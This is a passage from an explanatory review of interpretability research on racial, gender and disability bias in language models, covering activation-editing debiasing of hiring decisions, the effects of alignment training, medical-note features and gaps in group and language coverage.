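Here v is the original activation, u is the direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint. If texts about men average 5 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1, the edit sets this value to 3 for all texts. Setting it to zero instead severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that zero can be much further from normal activity than the midpoint.

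The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership of a college's alumni network. Models had favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from different texts with more explicit cues, so this is good evidence that the edit can transfer to a proxy. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but transferred poorly between prompts.

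Debiasing lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.10 points in Mistral Small, 0.48 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 in Gemma-3 12B. MMLU isn't designed to check whether a model can still infer that "my sister" refers to a woman, so this legitimate use of gender would need a separate test.

The edit removes a representation of the attribute but does not by itself measure indirect effects. The directions are chosen from differences in activations, regardless of how much they influence the decision. The smaller gaps after the edit are evidence that the edited directions together carried much of the attribute's influence. But the edit applies to every layer at once, so it cannot identify which component mattered. It also leaves the rest of each activation unchanged, so a classifier might still recover race or gender from what remains.

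### A difference that does not reach the decision

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked in the activations of three open models for a direction that represents a user's expertise. They took the average activation for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then added this direction to the models' activations, or subtracted it from them, while the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job.

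| Model | Expertise subtracted | Unchanged | Expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% hired | 49.6% hired | 74.6% hired |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% hired | 78.4% hired | 78.4% hired |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% hired | 95.3% hired | 98.9% hired |

Demographic details also shifted the models' activations along this direction. On professional questions, for example, Gemma-2-9B had higher expertise values for users who described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate bias, because the representations can affect decisions.

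The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. A large push along the direction changes decisions, but the difference between two demographic groups may be far too small to do so. Measuring the indirect effect of that difference would require changing one applicant's expertise value by exactly the amount that changing the name does. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise values than accepted ones, so the direction predicts that model's ordinary decisions poorly. The evidence for the demographic shifts is also unclear, because the paper's text describes differences between racial groups but a figure caption calls the race and gender differences non-significant.

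### What alignment training changes

Much of the influence of demographics on models' hiring decisions seems to emerge during *alignment*, the part of post-training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

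In ten pairs of pre- and post-alignment models, the advantages for women and for Black candidates each became about five times as large after alignment, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates became about two and a half times as large. Alignment also made qualifications count for roughly three and a half to four and a half times as much, because the models before alignment had barely responded to anything in the candidates' profiles. Race and gender therefore gained some influence relative to qualifications, while disability lost some.

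Wang and colleagues also looked inside three aligned models and found that, in all three, alignment had shifted disability's internal contribution to hiring less favourably than the contributions of race and gender. They suggest that the training data may be responsible, because the safety examples used to align one of the models, Olmo 3, discuss the treatment of disabled people less than that of women or racial groups. They did not edit the models or retrain them on different data, so neither the internal shift nor the training data has been tested as a cause.

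Alignment can also make a model less likely to detect race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, such as that "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Alignment reduced agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit prompts, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" to the negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would make that link in about 50% of its answers.

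Sun and colleagues tested how the smaller Llama 3 8B interpreted "black" and "white" by patching the words' activations into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. After alignment, activations from the implicit prompts pushed the answer towards colour, while activations from names such as "DeShawn" pushed it towards race. They propose that the aligned model has safeguards against racial bias but doesn't apply them when it fails to recognise that race may be involved.

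They then made the aligned 8B model more aware of race:

| Change to Llama 3 8B | Answers linking "black" to negative words |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| Activations from "Race: black and white" patched in | 71.2% |
| Fine-tuning of the early layers on sentences about race | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the late layers on the same sentences | 58.7% |

Sun and colleagues say that fine-tuning the early layers worked best, but fine-tuning the late layers gave results about equally far from 50%, on the opposite side. A better reason to choose the early layers is that after they were fine-tuned, the model avoided giving a clear answer in 3.7% of responses to other bias tests, compared with 17.4% for the late layers.

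It's less clear that the original answers were about race. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the aligned 70B model linked "black" to the negative words 93.6% of the time, about as often as without this statement. When names replaced the colour words, it did so 38.5% of the time. The model may therefore have learned to associate the colour black with negative things more than it learned a prejudice against Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for offensive output, but the results are weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

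This remedy is the opposite of Karvonen and Marks's, although each reduced the bias measured in its task. Karvonen and Marks removed race from hiring models, which had inferred it from names and used it in their decisions. Adding race helped in the word-pairing task because the model seemed not to represent that race might be involved. An engineer who edits race out of a hiring model should therefore check whether the model can still detect racist language in an application or an interviewer's notes.

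### Medical notes

Race is sometimes medically relevant, so removing it completely could make a model less accurate. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma-2 models for the sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White from a hospital discharge summary. The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

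Strengthening the feature raised the share of patients the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models' explanations never gave race as a reason. Ahsan and Wallace treat the increase as the effect of making a patient "more Black". But the feature also responds to violence and drug use, so strengthening it may have introduced those ideas without the models inferring them from race.

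They also tried switching the feature off, or ablating it. When asked to invent a patient with a cocaine problem, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and ablating the feature reduced it to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes, ablation did not reliably reduce racial bias.

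One explanation is that models spread information about race over many components. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons related to race in three open models, using toxic statements and clinical notes. Reversing and amplifying the activations of the chosen neurons changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained. The researchers conclude that the mechanisms are distributed. However, they searched only the last four layers and selected neurons by how well their output matched a probe's race direction, not by their indirect effect. They could therefore have missed a compact pathway earlier in the model.

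Earlier work by Ahsan and colleagues, summarised in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), fits their conclusion better. In a medical model, information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle feedforward layers, and patching it changed the model's clinical predictions. Information about race was more spread out and only partly responded to patching, so a method that works for gender may need many more edits to work for race.

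### Groups, languages and combined identities

Karvonen and Marks limited their edits to Black and White candidates and to men and women. They did not test other ethnic groups, non-binary people, age, pregnancy or disability. Omitting disability is important because Wang and colleagues found that it brought a penalty, but race and gender brought advantages. The artificial texts that Karvonen and Marks used to find their directions include credit decisions, but their realistic tests cover only hiring.

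Some groups are missing because the data contain almost nobody from them. The clinical notes that Hu and colleagues used include 17,281 annotated sentences but only three patients labelled as Native American or Alaska Native and none labelled as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. No analysis of these notes can show whether an edit would be safe for patients in these groups.

Translating an English test is not enough to cover another language. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that an existing Spanish version of WEAT used mostly feminine nouns for both science and art, such as "ciencia" and "escultura". Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar, and they had to rebalance the lists. Directions inside a model could have the same problem if researchers derived them from translated prompts. The experiment with Chilean surnames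 covered a setting that few American tests do, but it measured only the models' answers.

Wang and colleagues tested how combined identities affect models' decisions. They found no significant interactions between gender, race and disability, so the effect of being a Black woman, for example, was roughly what the separate effects of race and gender would predict. These models were unedited, and an edit could introduce interactions. Karvonen and Marks left combined identities to future work.

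Suppose that, after an edit, a model selects 40% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of White women and 40% of White men for interviews. If the four groups are the same size, the interview rate is 50% for Black candidates, White candidates, women and men. An audit that checked race and gender separately would find no gap, even though the rate for Black women is 20 percentage points lower than the rate for White women or Black men.
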